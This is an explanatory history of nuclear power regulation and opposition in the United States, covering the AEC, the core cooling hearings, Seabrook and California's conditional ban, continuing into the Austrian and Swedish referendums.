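That agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made the country's nuclear weapons. As Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also required it to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. There was hardly any private nuclear industry at the time, and most of the expertise was inside the AEC. A power company needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, reviewed each application.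 A three-member licensing board then held a public hearing on the construction permit. It held a second hearing, on the operating licence, only if someone with an interest in the matter asked for one, and by then the company had usually built most of the plant. Such people, called intervenors, could contest the evidence and appeal to the courts.

### Calvert Cliffs

The critics' first major victory was procedural. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. Because the AEC had more applications than it could handle and feared long delays, it decided to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments and to have its licensing boards consider environmental effects only if an intervenor raised them. Environmentalists sued over Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay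 in Maryland.

In July 1971 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the critics in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. The judges wrote that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could not "sit back, like an umpire". It had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm, whether or not anyone complained. James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, and his colleagues chose not to appeal. He told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles".

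The ruling bound the AEC's procedure but left the licensing decision to the agency, and Calvert Cliffs got its operating licence in 1974. The AEC licensed the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts fourteen months after the ruling, so the eighteen-month halt to all nuclear licensing described in Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* cannot be quite right. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) observed that the ruling implicitly put every other federal agency on notice too.

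### The emergency core cooling hearings

A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. Engineers had assumed that the containment building would hold even a molten core. Then utilities began ordering much larger reactors, and the Advisory Committee warned that the fuel might melt through the floor. In 1967 an AEC task force accepted that containment could fail if the emergency cooling did, so public safety depended on a system that nobody had tested at full scale.

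According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, researchers in Idaho let the water escape from a model core nine inches long and injected emergency coolant in tests in late 1970 and early 1971. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on the AEC's methods of prediction, though the model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to prove that real systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued "interim acceptance criteria" without a hearing. One of these limited the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal cladding during an accident to 2,300°F (1,260°C), since hotter cladding might become brittle and shatter.

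Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Daniel Ford, a young economist from Harvard, thought the criteria were inadequate. They worked under the name Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that academics had founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology. The group had shrunk from several hundred nominal supporters to a handful, and by early 1972 the two men were doing almost all of its work.

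The critics started with the Pilgrim plant, where the Union of Concerned Scientists raised thirty-one safety objections to the operating licence. The licensing board rejected seventeen, and the Union dropped three. The board treated ten others as attacks on the Atomic Energy Commission's general rules, which it had no power to change, and heard evidence on the remaining one.

Because similar objections were coming up at other plants, the AEC arranged a single national hearing on the criteria. It ran from January 1972 to July 1973, took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups took part. The Union provided the coalition's technical case. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, pointed out that the hearing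 board consisted of AEC employees, but they still considered the hearing a watershed because the public had never before been able to examine how the AEC made its safety policy.

The Union's best evidence came from the AEC's own files. In February 1971 the head of its reactor development division had written in a memorandum that "no assurance is yet available" that emergency coolant would reach the core at the intended rate and in time. In December a research group at Oak Ridge, one of the AEC's national laboratories, had written to the director of regulation that the 2,300°F limit was too high to keep the cladding from becoming brittle. AEC experts then disagreed with one another in public. The Advisory Committee stayed out of the dispute and told Schlesinger it would give advice only in written reports.

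Kendall at first assumed that officials were unaware of the problem. During the hearings he decided that they had known and covered it up, and that government researchers were under pressure to keep quiet, as he recalled in an interview, Aaserud's *Henry Kendall* (1986). He and Ford therefore sought out Ralph Nader, the country's best-known consumer campaigner, who took six months to become convinced that the technical case was sound. Nader brought a much larger audience, and in 1973 he sued to stop plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim criteria, a suit summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1973).

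The Union lost its own appeal over Pilgrim. It had asked the AEC to delay the licence until the national hearing was over, or to limit the plant to reduced power. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), the D.C. Circuit replied that this would let intervenors "impose a moratorium on licensing". The judges were also unimpressed by the documents, because the memorandum was older than the criteria and other experts disputed the Oak Ridge letter. The Union had won a hearing through its expertise, but the court would not put the Union's judgement above the AEC's.

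### What the hearings changed

In December 1973 the AEC announced its final criteria, which lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and tightened the calculations behind it. One NRC account describes the revisions as small but important, while another, *No Undue Risk*, calls the criteria so stringent that some manufacturers substantially redesigned their fuel and one utility closed an old plant instead of upgrading it. The science was unsettled. According to a report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (1975), many reactor designers thought the new rules excessively cautious, yet no computer program could adequately describe the accident they covered. The AEC also spent much more on research, including a test reactor in Idaho where scientists simulated broken pipes in the late 1970s and 1980s.

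Critics had long complained that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated reactors. In 1974 Congress split it into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation, and a separate agency for research and development, which was later absorbed into the Department of Energy. To protect the NRC's independence, Congress gave its five commissioners staggered terms and allowed no more than three from one party.

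Kendall saw the end of the AEC as a consequence of the safety controversy, and he was partly right, because the critics had discredited the old arrangement. But people who wanted more reactors also had reasons to replace it. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon had asked for a new agency that he hoped would license plants faster.

### Why the Union asked for safe reactors

The licensing system encouraged critics to make moderate demands. A board could ask whether Pilgrim's cooling system met the rules, but it had no authority to consider whether the United States should have nuclear power, a question Congress had already decided. Critics who wanted to cross-examine the AEC's engineers had to argue about technical details such as pipes and cladding.

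Kendall also believed that a critic's technical case had to be unassailable, because opponents would never let a small group forget an exaggeration that government or industry could survive. The Union mostly avoided joint work with other environmental organisations because he considered many of them poorly informed. A demand to abolish all reactors would have rested on judgements about energy and society, on which a physicist had no special authority.

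John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, took a different course. Their position gave unusual weight to their 1969 warning that permitted radiation from nuclear plants could cause thousands of cancers. At first they wanted the limits cut to a tenth, and later no releases at all. Most radiation specialists thought their estimates far too high, but in 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would reduce permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to undercut its critics. This was close to Gamson's pre-emption, since the AEC conceded much of what its critics had asked for while continuing to reject the critics themselves.

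The Union's credibility grew. In 1974 it and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, argued that a large AEC study had seriously underestimated the danger of reactor accidents (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). Other experts had doubts too, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's executive summary. Officials took notice of the Union even if they did not like it. Denton, an NRC official, called it "hardly an unbiased observer" in a 1987 reply, *The NRC Doesn't Cut Corners on Safety*.

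There is little sign that the Union was co-opted. Its money came first from Kendall and Ford themselves, then from a few donors and foundations, and eventually from thousands of small contributors. People who needed jobs in the industry were less free to criticize it. One of the Union's early collaborators, a graduate student in nuclear engineering, withdrew after learning that he would have no future in the field if he remained a critic.

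Asking for safe reactors also did not commit the Union to believing that the industry could build them. By 1986 Kendall considered nuclear power a derelict technology and was pleased that the Union had helped expose its faults. The Clamshell Alliance, whose members occupied a reactor site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and the states that halted new plants would have agreed with his view of the technology, whatever they thought of his methods.

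### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out of the reactor. The emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The plant did not release large amounts of dangerous radiation, but thousands of people fled.

The accident supported the Union's view that a serious loss of coolant was a real possibility. It also exposed a large gap in the core cooling hearings, which had focused on whether the equipment would work after a large pipe broke. This accident began with a small failure and became serious because operators turned down equipment that was working. The NRC then put much more emphasis on operator training, control rooms, small failures and emergency planning.

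### Did safety demands become a de facto ban?

American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and four in 1975. They cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered none for three decades. According to a 2008 Congressional Budget Office report on nuclear power, 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates, even without interest. Supporters of nuclear power often blame regulation, and if they are right, the safety rules were in effect a ban.

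The rules cost money. Regulators could order changes at plants they had already licensed, and by 1976 they had ordered 64 safety upgrades at a small reactor at Humboldt Bay, California. The reactor shut that year for refuelling and earthquake work and never reopened. Changes were more expensive at half-built plants, where workers might have to tear out what they had just installed.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains the collapse in reactor orders better than Three Mile Island or the final core cooling criteria do. The collapse came before the accident and just after the criteria appeared. Electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, and utilities had ordered plants expecting that to continue. After the oil embargo, growth fell by more than half. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which reactor safety rules cannot explain.

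High interest rates then made every delay more expensive. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant in equal annual instalments, all borrowed at 12 per cent. If construction takes five years, it will owe about $1.3 billion on completion, and if it takes twelve, about $2 billion. Intervenors and new rules caused some of the delays. Others happened because utilities slowed construction when they no longer needed the power, or because builders made mistakes. At Zimmer, in Ohio, the NRC stopped most work in 1982 over faulty construction and poor quality records, and the owners converted the nearly finished plant to burn coal. The expense could be attributed to either regulation or bad construction.

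Comparisons between countries offer some support for the claim that regulation contributed to rising American costs. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear technology. If so, something about American conditions drove costs up. Regulation is an obvious candidate, and another is the industry's structure, with dozens of utilities ordering plants to different designs.

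Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accused Lovering and colleagues of selecting data and of including misleading figures from early demonstration reactors. Their most important objection was to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. This matters here because safety critics most likely affected costs through delay, and overnight figures leave out much of what delay costs.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, examined what construction money was spent on. Over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that rise. In recent plants, workers' productivity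 was as much as thirteen times lower than the industry had expected. These findings suggest that regulation was not the only cause of rising costs, but they do not show exactly how much it contributed, because some of the extra supervision was there to satisfy inspectors.

Shoreham, on Long Island, is the best example of a safety requirement that had the effect of a ban. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required workable plans for evacuating the area around a plant. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no plan could work and refused to take part in one. The utility had spent more than $5 billion by 1989, when it agreed to sell the finished plant to the state for one dollar. The plant never produced power commercially. Safety demands could close a particular plant, and they made others more expensive, but the fall in demand seems a more important reason why utilities stopped ordering reactors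 in the mid-1970s.

### From stopping plants to keeping them open

By 2018, cheap natural gas was the main threat to existing reactors. In *The Nuclear Power Dilemma*, published that year, the Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that more than a third of American plants, with 22 per cent of nuclear capacity, were unprofitable or due to close. If gas and coal replaced them, the power industry's cumulative carbon emissions could be 4 to 6 per cent higher by 2035. The Union preferred a price on carbon or a low-carbon electricity standard, but it would accept temporary subsidies for struggling plants that met strong safety standards.

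The Union could change its mind about the value of nuclear power more easily than abolitionists could have, because it had always objected to dangerous reactors rather than to all reactors. It did not have to withdraw anything it had said about emergency cooling.

### The rewriting of the rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to revise its regulations wholesale. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* gives the deadlines as nine months for proposed rules and eighteen months, or November 2026, for final ones. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had dismissed a sitting NRC commissioner. Commissioners' staggered terms offer less protection if a president can end them early.

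The proposals have been large. One in July 2026 ran to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026), and another in September covers existing plants as well as new applicants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The NRC finished its first major change to the reactor rules under the order only in late October, a month before the deadline. Companies may now support an application with test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programmes, but they must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant would differ (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

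The Union's objection to this route starts with the Energy Department's own standards. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, it accuses the department of cutting hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and leaving much to the companies' discretion. If that is right, a good deal depends on how closely the NRC examines the data it receives.

In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a change the committee's chairman welcomed. Under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. But its most important warning, in the 1960s, concerned larger versions of a familiar design. The rule also allows for "emerging safety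 issues", so whether the committee could give such a warning again will depend on who decides that an issue is emerging.

People have tried to loosen the rules before. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of efforts to reform the NRC and favours targeted changes. Some loosening is reasonable. In 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic calculations of emergency cooling, after years of experiments had shown that the 1973 methods were too pessimistic. The 2025 order, by contrast, set a deadline for changing nearly all the rules at once, without first waiting for such evidence.

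Some of the critics' gains from the 1970s have lasted better than others. Manufacturers did not undo their fuel redesigns when a new president took office. The law still separates promoting nuclear power from regulating it, but Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as refocusing the NRC on encouraging new nuclear power, which was once the AEC's job. The Calvert Cliffs ruling is also weaker, because in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies about what an environmental review must cover.

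The Union has had to defend the NRC while continuing to attack its decisions. Edwin Lyman, the Union's director of nuclear power safety, responded to the Energy Department's changes by calling for the NRC to be preserved as an independent regulator. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (September 2026), he accused the agency of neglecting the threat of terrorism.

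## American nuclear power: the Seabrook occupations and California's conditional ban

The Union of Concerned Scientists argued about pipes and cladding because a licensing board could not consider whether the country should have reactors at all. Other opponents thought that was the only question that mattered. In New Hampshire they occupied the Seabrook building site to try to stop the plant, and in California they put the question to a vote. Both efforts failed. But six days before the California vote, the state's legislature passed a milder law that has kept new reactors out of the state for fifty years.

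### The Clamshell Alliance

Direct action against nuclear power in New England began in 1974, when veterans of the movement against the Vietnam War opposed a nuclear plant proposed for Montague, Massachusetts. One of them toppled a weather tower at the site and turned himself in. He turned his trial into a debate about nuclear power and was acquitted on a technicality. In July 1976, with the Montague plant postponed indefinitely, the group joined others to form the Clamshell Alliance to oppose two reactors that the Public Service Company of New Hampshire was about to build on the coast at Seabrook.

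The Alliance declared itself "unalterably opposed to the construction of this and any other nuclear plant". Its members saw nuclear power as a way for industry and government to dominate everyone else, according to *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey 1986), which draws partly on meetings the anthropologist Gary Downey attended in 1978 and 1979. They wanted solar and other small-scale energy under local control, so no improvement in reactor safety could have satisfied them. They also believed that earlier opponents had failed to stop a single plant because those opponents had worked through hearings and courts. Their model was Wyhl, in West Germany, where 28,000 protesters forced their way onto a reactor site in 1975. The protesters held the site for more than a year, and the plant was never built.

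Because members objected to domination, they would not let a majority overrule a minority. A proposal had to pass local, regional and Alliance-wide meetings without a blocking objection, so in principle one person could stop it. Thirteen regions sent spokespersons to the Coordinating Committee, which needed at least two months to reach a decision because each new proposal went back to the local groups.

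For a while this worked well. Police arrested 18 people at the first occupation in August 1976 and 180 at the second, three weeks later. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people occupied the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. The protesters refused bail, and the state held them for up to two weeks in National Guard armouries, where they kept making decisions by consensus. According to Poster House's *Seabrook Occupation & Restoration*, their detention was costing the state tens of thousands of dollars by the time it released them. The Alliance does not seem to have lost much credibility by breaking the law at this stage. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*, published that May, found farmers, doctors, housewives and blue-collar workers among its supporters. Within a year, about three dozen similar alliances had formed around the country.

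### The legal rally and the split

By May 1978 more than 5,000 people had trained for another occupation. Thomas Rath, New Hampshire's attorney general, then offered the Alliance the site for a three-day legal rally if it called the occupation off. The Coordinating Committee had no time to consult everyone. It accepted because it feared that refusing would lose the support of nearby landowners, who controlled access to the site. More than 20,000 people came, but construction continued, and many members accused the committee of elitism.

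By Gamson's two tests this was close to co-optation, because the state's chief law officer had bargained with the Alliance as a legitimate group but had conceded nothing about the reactors. Many activists date the decline to that decision, according to the Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, an account on a website that preserves the group's history. According to the same account, Rath later ran public and government relations for Northeast Utilities during its takeover of Seabrook's owner.

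At a congress in January 1979 the members considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March more than 150 of them met in Worcester, Massachusetts, and agreed by consensus that a 90 per cent majority could break a deadlock. The new rule did not settle the next dispute. In June one faction proposed cutting the fences at Seabrook and wearing helmets and gas masks. Others thought that cutting a fence was violent and that protective clothing would provoke the police. The faction left to form the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which required only a 75 per cent majority. That October, 400 police officers used water cannon, tear gas and, in some cases, clubs to keep 3,000 of its supporters off the site. In May 1980, 900 officers easily turned back 1,800. By early 1982 neither group was meeting.

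Downey traces the split to members' commitments to stopping nuclear power and to being an organisation of equals who coerced nobody. These were compatible at first, but as the Alliance grew and the police became better prepared, each remedy for its failures meant compromising one to save the other. Downey was replying to the sociologist Steven Barkan, who thought the Alliance was too small to disrupt construction and so depended on public support, but that the moderate tactics that won this support angered its own members. Downey objects that the Alliance was weak partly because its members had chosen to rule out more disruptive tactics.

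The historian Barbara Epstein, in *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution*, describes the Alliance as part of a wider direct action movement that hoped to base all of society on equality and nonviolence. She had joined a later part of this movement in California and gone to jail with other members. If she is right, the Alliance's members were campaigning for consensus itself, so they could not treat it as just an inefficient way to run meetings.

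The demand for abolition, which both factions shared, is not the cause in either explanation. But it probably made the quarrel harder for the Alliance to survive. People who wanted safer reactors could count a design change as progress, but the Alliance had no such partial success to count while the reactors were still being built.

### What became of the reactors

The company finished one of its two reactors and abandoned the other, partly built, in the 1980s. In January 1988 it became the first major American utility to go bankrupt since the Depression. The finished reactor began commercial operation in 1990. It cost more than $6 billion, although the original estimate for both reactors was under $1 billion. Northeast Utilities bought the company in 1992, and the reactor still runs.

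Reactor orders had already collapsed by 1975, before the Alliance existed, so the Seabrook occupation probably deserves little credit for the industry's decline. Tom Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however, told the Boston Globe that the anti-nuclear movement was a large part of the reason the country never built the 1,000 reactors that politicians had promised. The article, *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017), describes the movement as "crystallized by the occupation of Seabrook".

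Two other decisions hurt Seabrook's owner more directly. The company had been charging customers for the plant during construction, and the Alliance had urged people to withhold those payments. In November 1978 Hugh Gallen defeated the governor who had jailed the protesters, largely by opposing the construction charge, and in 1979 New Hampshire banned it. The company therefore had to borrow for a decade without any income from the plant. Then Massachusetts, whose border is a few miles away, refused to take part in evacuation planning, as Suffolk County had at Shoreham, and this delayed the operating licence.

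The 1979 law was what Mathiesen called a negative reform, one that removes something the system needs. It probably did the company more harm than the occupations did, although it did not mention safety or stop anyone from building a reactor. The Alliance helped make the plant a political issue in the state, but so did the size of people's electricity bills.

### Proposition 15

Californians can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. In 1976 opponents of nuclear power used this procedure to propose the Nuclear Safeguards Initiative, or Proposition 15. In *A Down-Home Review of Power*, Ralph Nader presented the measure as a way to make the industry prove its claims about safety.

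The measure set two conditions. Either Congress had to remove the Price-Anderson Act's $560 million limit on what the industry would pay after an accident or the plants' owners had to waive it, and full compensation had to be assured. California's legislature also had to find, by a two-thirds vote, that safety systems worked and that waste would not escape. The evidence on safety systems, including emergency core cooling, had to come from comprehensive tests of similar systems in actual operation. If the conditions were not met, no new plants could be built, and existing ones would have to cut output to 60 per cent of capacity and later by a further 10 per cent a year. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, calculated that construction would have ended by June 1979 and all nuclear power in the state by June 1987.

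The campaign had some technical credibility because three General Electric engineers had resigned that February and endorsed it. After the state's supreme court struck down limits on campaign spending, utilities and manufacturers could draw on $7 million to oppose the measure, while supporters had $1 million. A federal energy agency also sent nearly 80,000 pro-nuclear pamphlets to California. On 8 June the measure lost by about two to one.

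Money probably doesn't fully explain the measure's defeat. Pacific Gas and Electric's *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis from the winning side, concluded that voters found the measure too drastic. The company's side had stressed that closing existing plants would raise bills and eliminate jobs. A measure that spared those plants would have been harder to attack this way.

### Did the failed ban produce the conditional one?

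On 2 June the California legislature enacted three bills that spared existing plants. The first barred new plants until the federal government had identified a technology for reprocessing used fuel. The second barred them until it had approved a demonstrated means of permanently disposing of high-level waste. The third delayed approval of new plants until the completion of a study on building reactors underground. The state's Energy Commission decides whether the federal government has met the waste condition, and the legislature can overrule a finding that it has.

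Good evidence suggests that these laws came out of the fight over Proposition 15. The Assembly committee that proposed them explained its reasoning in a report subtitled *A Policy Analysis of Proposition 15 and its Alternatives*. Legislators finished the work just before the vote, and the initiative very likely explains why they acted that week. This looks like the radical flank effect, with the prospect of a shutdown making a conditional ban seem reasonable.

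It is harder to show that the legislature would otherwise have done nothing. Earlier bills of the same kind that had died in committee would be evidence, as would letters in which legislators or lobbyists accepted the waste condition in order to defeat the initiative. Other states offer a rough comparison. Voters in Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington rejected similar initiatives that November. Montana and Oregon later adopted restrictions by popular vote, but the other four have no such law today. Connecticut, Wisconsin and Kentucky passed waste conditions even though their citizens cannot put laws on the ballot. A failed ban was therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a conditional one, though the later states had California's law to copy.

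*Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* suggests that the three bills, in turn, persuaded many undecided voters that the initiative's harsher terms were premature. The bills probably did not decide the result alone, since about one voter in six would have had to switch sides to change it. But the ban's supporters may still have lost some votes to a compromise that would not have existed without their efforts.

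### The Supreme Court's economic reading

Federal pre-emption was the obvious threat to the new laws. Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, and a district court ruled that the Atomic Energy Act pre-empted the waste law. An appeals court reversed the ruling, and in April 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *PG&E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). The result surprised many observers, according to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983).

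Justice Byron White's majority opinion held that Congress had given the federal government sole authority over nuclear safety, so a state could not halt construction because it thought reactors dangerous, even temporarily, until the federal government had dealt with the danger. But states had always decided whether they needed more power stations, of what type and at what cost, and Congress had left them that authority. The case therefore depended on why California had passed the law.

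California's answer concerned the storage of used fuel, which reactors keep at the plant in pools of water designed for short stays. If there is nowhere to send the fuel, the pools fill up and the reactor may have to shut, which makes it a poor investment however safe it is. The Assembly committee had written in 1976 that the waste problem was "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The U.S. Supreme Court's sources on the risk of shutdowns included an affidavit from Dale Bridenbaugh, one of the three engineers who had left General Electric.

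The utilities replied that the law had grown out of Proposition 15, which was plainly about safety. White answered that Proposition 15 had not passed and that its "pedigree" did not taint other laws. He also declined to look for California's true motive, because legislators vote for a bill for many reasons and a state that wanted no reactors could refuse them one at a time on economic grounds. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state should also be free to ban new plants out of fear of an accident.

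The ruling suggests that Proposition 15 might have achieved less if it had passed. It required findings about emergency cooling and the escape of radioactivity, which White reserved for the federal government, and its liability condition conflicted with an act of Congress. The milder law survived because its drafters had based it on cost. But opponents then had to rely on a law that could not openly cite safety, though many of them believed nuclear power was unsafe.

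### Whether the condition was a ban in disguise

Critics of Proposition 15 called it a thinly disguised moratorium, and the charge fits that measure fairly well. Congress had renewed the liability limit by an overwhelming majority in December 1975, so it was very unlikely to repeal the limit within a year.

The case against the waste law is weaker but still serious. In 1976 it was widely known that a permanent repository was years away, and some supporters of the law surely hoped it would take a long time. San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its planned Sundesert plant in 1978, when it could not meet the law's condition and the legislature would not exempt it. The district court found that the laws made further investment in nuclear plants an unreasonable risk for the two larger utilities.

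The federal government kept promising to meet California's condition. In 1982 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to start taking the waste by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site in 1987, and the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. California controlled none of these decisions. The industry maintained that disposal was a solved problem, and the law required little more than that the government act as if this were true. The law became a ban because the government did not do so. For much of that time, it prohibited reactors that hardly anyone wanted to build, since utilities in states without such laws were not ordering them either.

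### Repeals, and California in late 2026

States have been dropping these laws without waiting for a repository. The U.S. Department of Energy lists full repeals in Wisconsin (2016), Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021) and West Virginia (2022). Illinois lifted the last part of its ban at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*, and New Jersey followed in April. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which favours new reactors, attributes the change to rising demand for electricity, climate targets and hopes of economic development.

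A legislature can easily undo a condition by rewording it, as New Jersey's did. The state had required a federally approved method of waste disposal, which no company could offer. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion*, officials may now approve a plant that stores its waste safely under NRC rules, as existing plants already do.

After New Jersey's repeal, eight states still had long-standing restrictions, according to an industry count in World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Minnesota bans new reactors outright, Oregon requires both a federal repository and a statewide vote, and Rhode Island and Vermont require only their legislatures' approval. Restrictions still have some support. A December 2025 study for Hawaii advised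 the state to keep its restriction, and the chair of the New York Senate's energy committee has planned a bill for a new two-year moratorium.

California's law still stands, and the federal government has still not met its condition. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have exempted advanced reactors, but in August the legislature agreed only to have the Energy Commission study them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed nuclear assessment legislation on 30 September, though the title of his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), mentions only fusion. Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, predates the law and is exempt from it. It may run until 2030, and Newsom said in August that he would not extend that date (Baustin, *Gavin Newsom says he won’t extend operations*, 2026).

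Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, finds that the state's lawmakers now worry much less about used fuel than about reaching their target of 100% clean electricity by 2045. This puts the law's defenders in an awkward position, because the law's condition concerns waste, which is no longer their main objection. Some argue that new reactors would cost too much, which is the kind of reason the Supreme Court accepted. The Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) relies heavily on safety instead. It quotes a campaigner who calls it "reckless to consider lifting California's moratorium" while the Trump administration is loosening federal safety rules.

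## European nuclear power: referendums and phase-outs in Austria, Sweden and Germany

American opponents of nuclear power won safety rules and a few state laws against new plants, while opponents in Austria, Sweden and Germany persuaded their parliaments to promise an end to nuclear power. Austria never switched on its only reactor, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Sweden promised in 1980 to close all its reactors, but it still runs six and plans to build more.

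### Austria's vote on Zwentendorf

Austria's parliament unanimously backed nuclear power in the 1960s. In 1972 work began on the first of three planned plants, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, about 30 kilometres upstream from Vienna. Its 692-megawatt reactor would have supplied about a tenth of the country's electricity. In 1976 the government started a campaign to teach citizens about the benefits and safety of nuclear power, but it set off a public argument that led to large demonstrations in 1977. The opponents included conservatives concerned with heritage and family, left-wing utopians, environmentalists and sceptical engineers. Stopping one plant was a goal they could share, though they would have struggled to agree on an energy policy.

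Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, let the voters decide. On 5 November 1978 they voted on whether a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, including the start-up of the Zwentendorf plant, should take effect. The noes won by 50.47 per cent to 49.53, a margin of 30,068 votes out of almost 3.2 million, and the plant did not open.

Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave supporters of the opposition People's Party a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. Nobody knows how many did so, but a small number would have been enough to change the result. He stayed in office, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The anti-nuclear movement turned a settled policy into an open question, but it is less clear that it persuaded half the country.

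On 15 December 1978 Austria's parliament outlawed the use of nuclear fission for energy supply. The ban went further than the referendum required, since voters had rejected only a single plant. Some politicians kept trying to lift it until the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. In 1997 parliament unanimously reaffirmed the country's opposition to nuclear power, and in 1999 it put the ban into constitutional law.

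Abolition was expensive for the owners, who had spent 5.2 billion schillings (about €1.4 billion in recent money) on a power station that never produced power. They later built a coal- and gas-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr. But Austria did not have to replace any electricity it was already using, and no town depended on a working reactor for jobs.

### Sweden's three ways to say no

Sweden had six reactors in operation by 1980 and six more finished or under construction. Thorbjörn Fälldin, whose Centre Party had its roots among farmers, became prime minister in 1976 after promising to end nuclear power. His coalition broke up over the issue two years later. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Social Democrats, who had built up the nuclear programme, agreed to a referendum, which also kept the question out of that autumn's general election.

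Swedish voters had three options on 23 March 1980, all of them proposals to phase out nuclear power. Option 1, which the conservative Moderate Party supported, would do so at a pace that allowed for the electricity needed to maintain employment and welfare. Until renewable energy was available, Sweden would use at most twelve reactors, and safety would determine the order in which they closed.

The Social Democrats and the Liberals supported Option 2. The front of its ballot paper was almost identical to Option 1's, but the back added energy conservation, public ownership of nuclear plants and a tax on excessive profits from hydroelectric power. There were two such similar options mainly because the Moderates would not accept the passage on ownership and profits. The Centre Party, the Communists and the Christian Democrats supported Option 3, which called for closing the six operating reactors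 within ten years, never starting the others and banning uranium mining.

Option 2 won 39.1 per cent of the vote, Option 3 won 38.7 and Option 1 won 18.9. The remaining 3.3 per cent of ballots were blank.

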